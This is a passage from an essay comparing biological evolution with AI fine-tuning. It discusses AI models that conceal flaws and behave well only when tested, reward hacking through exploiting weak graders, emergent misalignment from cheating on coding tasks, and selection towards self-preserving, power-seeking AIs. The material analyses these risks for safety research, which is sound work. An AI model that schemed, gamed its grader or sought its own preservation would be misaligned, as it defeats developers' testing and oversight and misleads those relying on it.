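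### Evolution as grounds for optimism

Another argument uses the comparison against the warning. Its proponents say that evolution selected for particular traits, never for reproductive success as such, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favoured those traits. The favoured traits also kept changing. Dark moths did better in England while soot blackened the cities, and light ones did better again after the air cleared. In some bacteria, selection can favour a toxin and its antidote while both are rare. Once every surviving competitor is immune, it favours losing the toxin but keeping the antidote. Once few bacteria still make the toxin, it favours losing the antidote too.

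On this account, people still have the desires that selection gave them, including desires to have children and look after them. Forager parents limited the size of their families, sometimes by infanticide, long before modern contraception. In one 2022 survey, 78% of people had children or wanted them. Consistently rewarding an AI for caring about human wellbeing would be more like selecting for parental care than for fitness in general. Parental care has survived an enormous growth in human abilities, so the trained goal might survive a similar growth in an AI's abilities.

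Critics agree that the old drives persist but see this as the problem, because a drive can stay the same while its consequences change, as happened with the taste for sugar. An AI might have behaved well because of some other drive, which would produce different behaviour once people could no longer switch the AI off. In response, a proponent of the optimistic argument accepted that behaviour might shift by some unknown amount in new circumstances, and rejected only the claim that human history shows the shift will be catastrophic.

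Part of this dispute can't be settled, because the same history fits many descriptions of what evolution was selecting for. If the target was the largest possible family, people in rich countries are failing badly, but if it was the number of living members of a species, humans are doing well, with about 8 billion alive compared to only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a fixed grader makes the target much less ambiguous. But the grader usually only approximates what the developer wants. For example, the developer may want correct code, while the grader only checks whether the code passes a handful of tests.

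The optimistic argument works only if training selects the trait the developer wants. A grader that reads responses can reward caring behaviour whether or not the model cares. Robust generalisation would help only if the selected traits were the right ones. Emergent misalignment after training on real coding tasks shows that a habit of cheating can generalise too.

### Selection between AI systems

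The arguments so far concern a single model. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will also act between AI systems. The systems vary, companies copy some more than others, and the copies resemble the originals, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Since such selection tends to favour selfish creatures, he expects competition to produce AIs that seek to preserve themselves and gain power.

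Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. Using Godfrey-Smith's scales, they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more intelligent agents direct it. Engineers redesign systems in large leaps and borrow ideas from competitors, whereas typical natural selection accumulates small changes within separate lineages. They think domestication is a better comparison, because breeders have selected dogs and livestock intensely, often for docility. Fierce market competition likewise need not favour ruthless products. But they agree with Hendrycks that selection could favour the dangerous traits he describes if superintelligent AIs "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

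The mechanisms of fine-tuning support Boudry and Friederich's argument. No part of a network can leave more copies than the rest, and a rollout receives no reward for persisting. Pressure towards self-preservation therefore has to come from the tasks and the grader. Self-preservation could still arise as a means to some other goal, but the argument for this doesn't depend on natural selection.

However, domestication requires a breeder who can see the trait. It is easy to notice that a dog bites, but a model may behave well only when it is being tested. Suppose that 90% of a developer's candidate models have the intended motives, 9% have visible flaws and 1% have flaws they conceal. The tests reject 10% of the good models, 95% of the visibly flawed ones and none of those that conceal their flaws. Among the models that pass, 98.2% are good, 0.5% have visible flaws and 1.2% have concealed ones.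 Testing has cut the share of bad models from 10% to about 1.8%, but most of those left have flaws the developer can't detect. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* warns that repeated testing could favour competent schemers in this way, although a schemer that can't tell a test from a real opportunity may still get caught.

### Better aim and greater speed

The most reassuring difference from evolution is that a grader can score conduct directly. Natural selection could discourage dishonesty only where lying reduced the number of surviving offspring, but a developer can penalise a lie on the prompt where it occurs. A developer can also write prompts about situations that don't exist yet. Evolution couldn't prepare humans for contraception before someone invented it. However, it's hard to stage a convincing test of what an AI would do with real power over people.

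The same control makes mistakes in the grader more harmful. Suppose honest solutions to a set of programming tasks pass the tests 60% of the time, while a trick that exploits the tests always passes, and the model uses the trick in 0.1% of responses. With ideal filtering, each round multiplies the odds of the trick by 1.67, so more than half of the responses use it after 14 rounds. A gene with a 1% advantage would need about 700 generations to spread that far. Similarly, if the target in Lo and Zhao's model is wrong, more variants only move the lineage to it faster.

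If the trick had a probability of one in a million, it would probably never appear in a run as long as the one by Yue and colleagues. Many current models probably finish training without learning some forms of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. This protection weakens as models improve, because a model that understands how the tests work can find the trick far more often than blind variation would, just as it can find more correct solutions.

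Training a single lineage removes the contest for survival that worries Hendrycks, but it also removes the rivals that could displace a model that has gone wrong. If a developer discovers late that the model has learned to exploit the grader, correcting the grader stops the reward for the exploit but doesn't undo the earlier updates.
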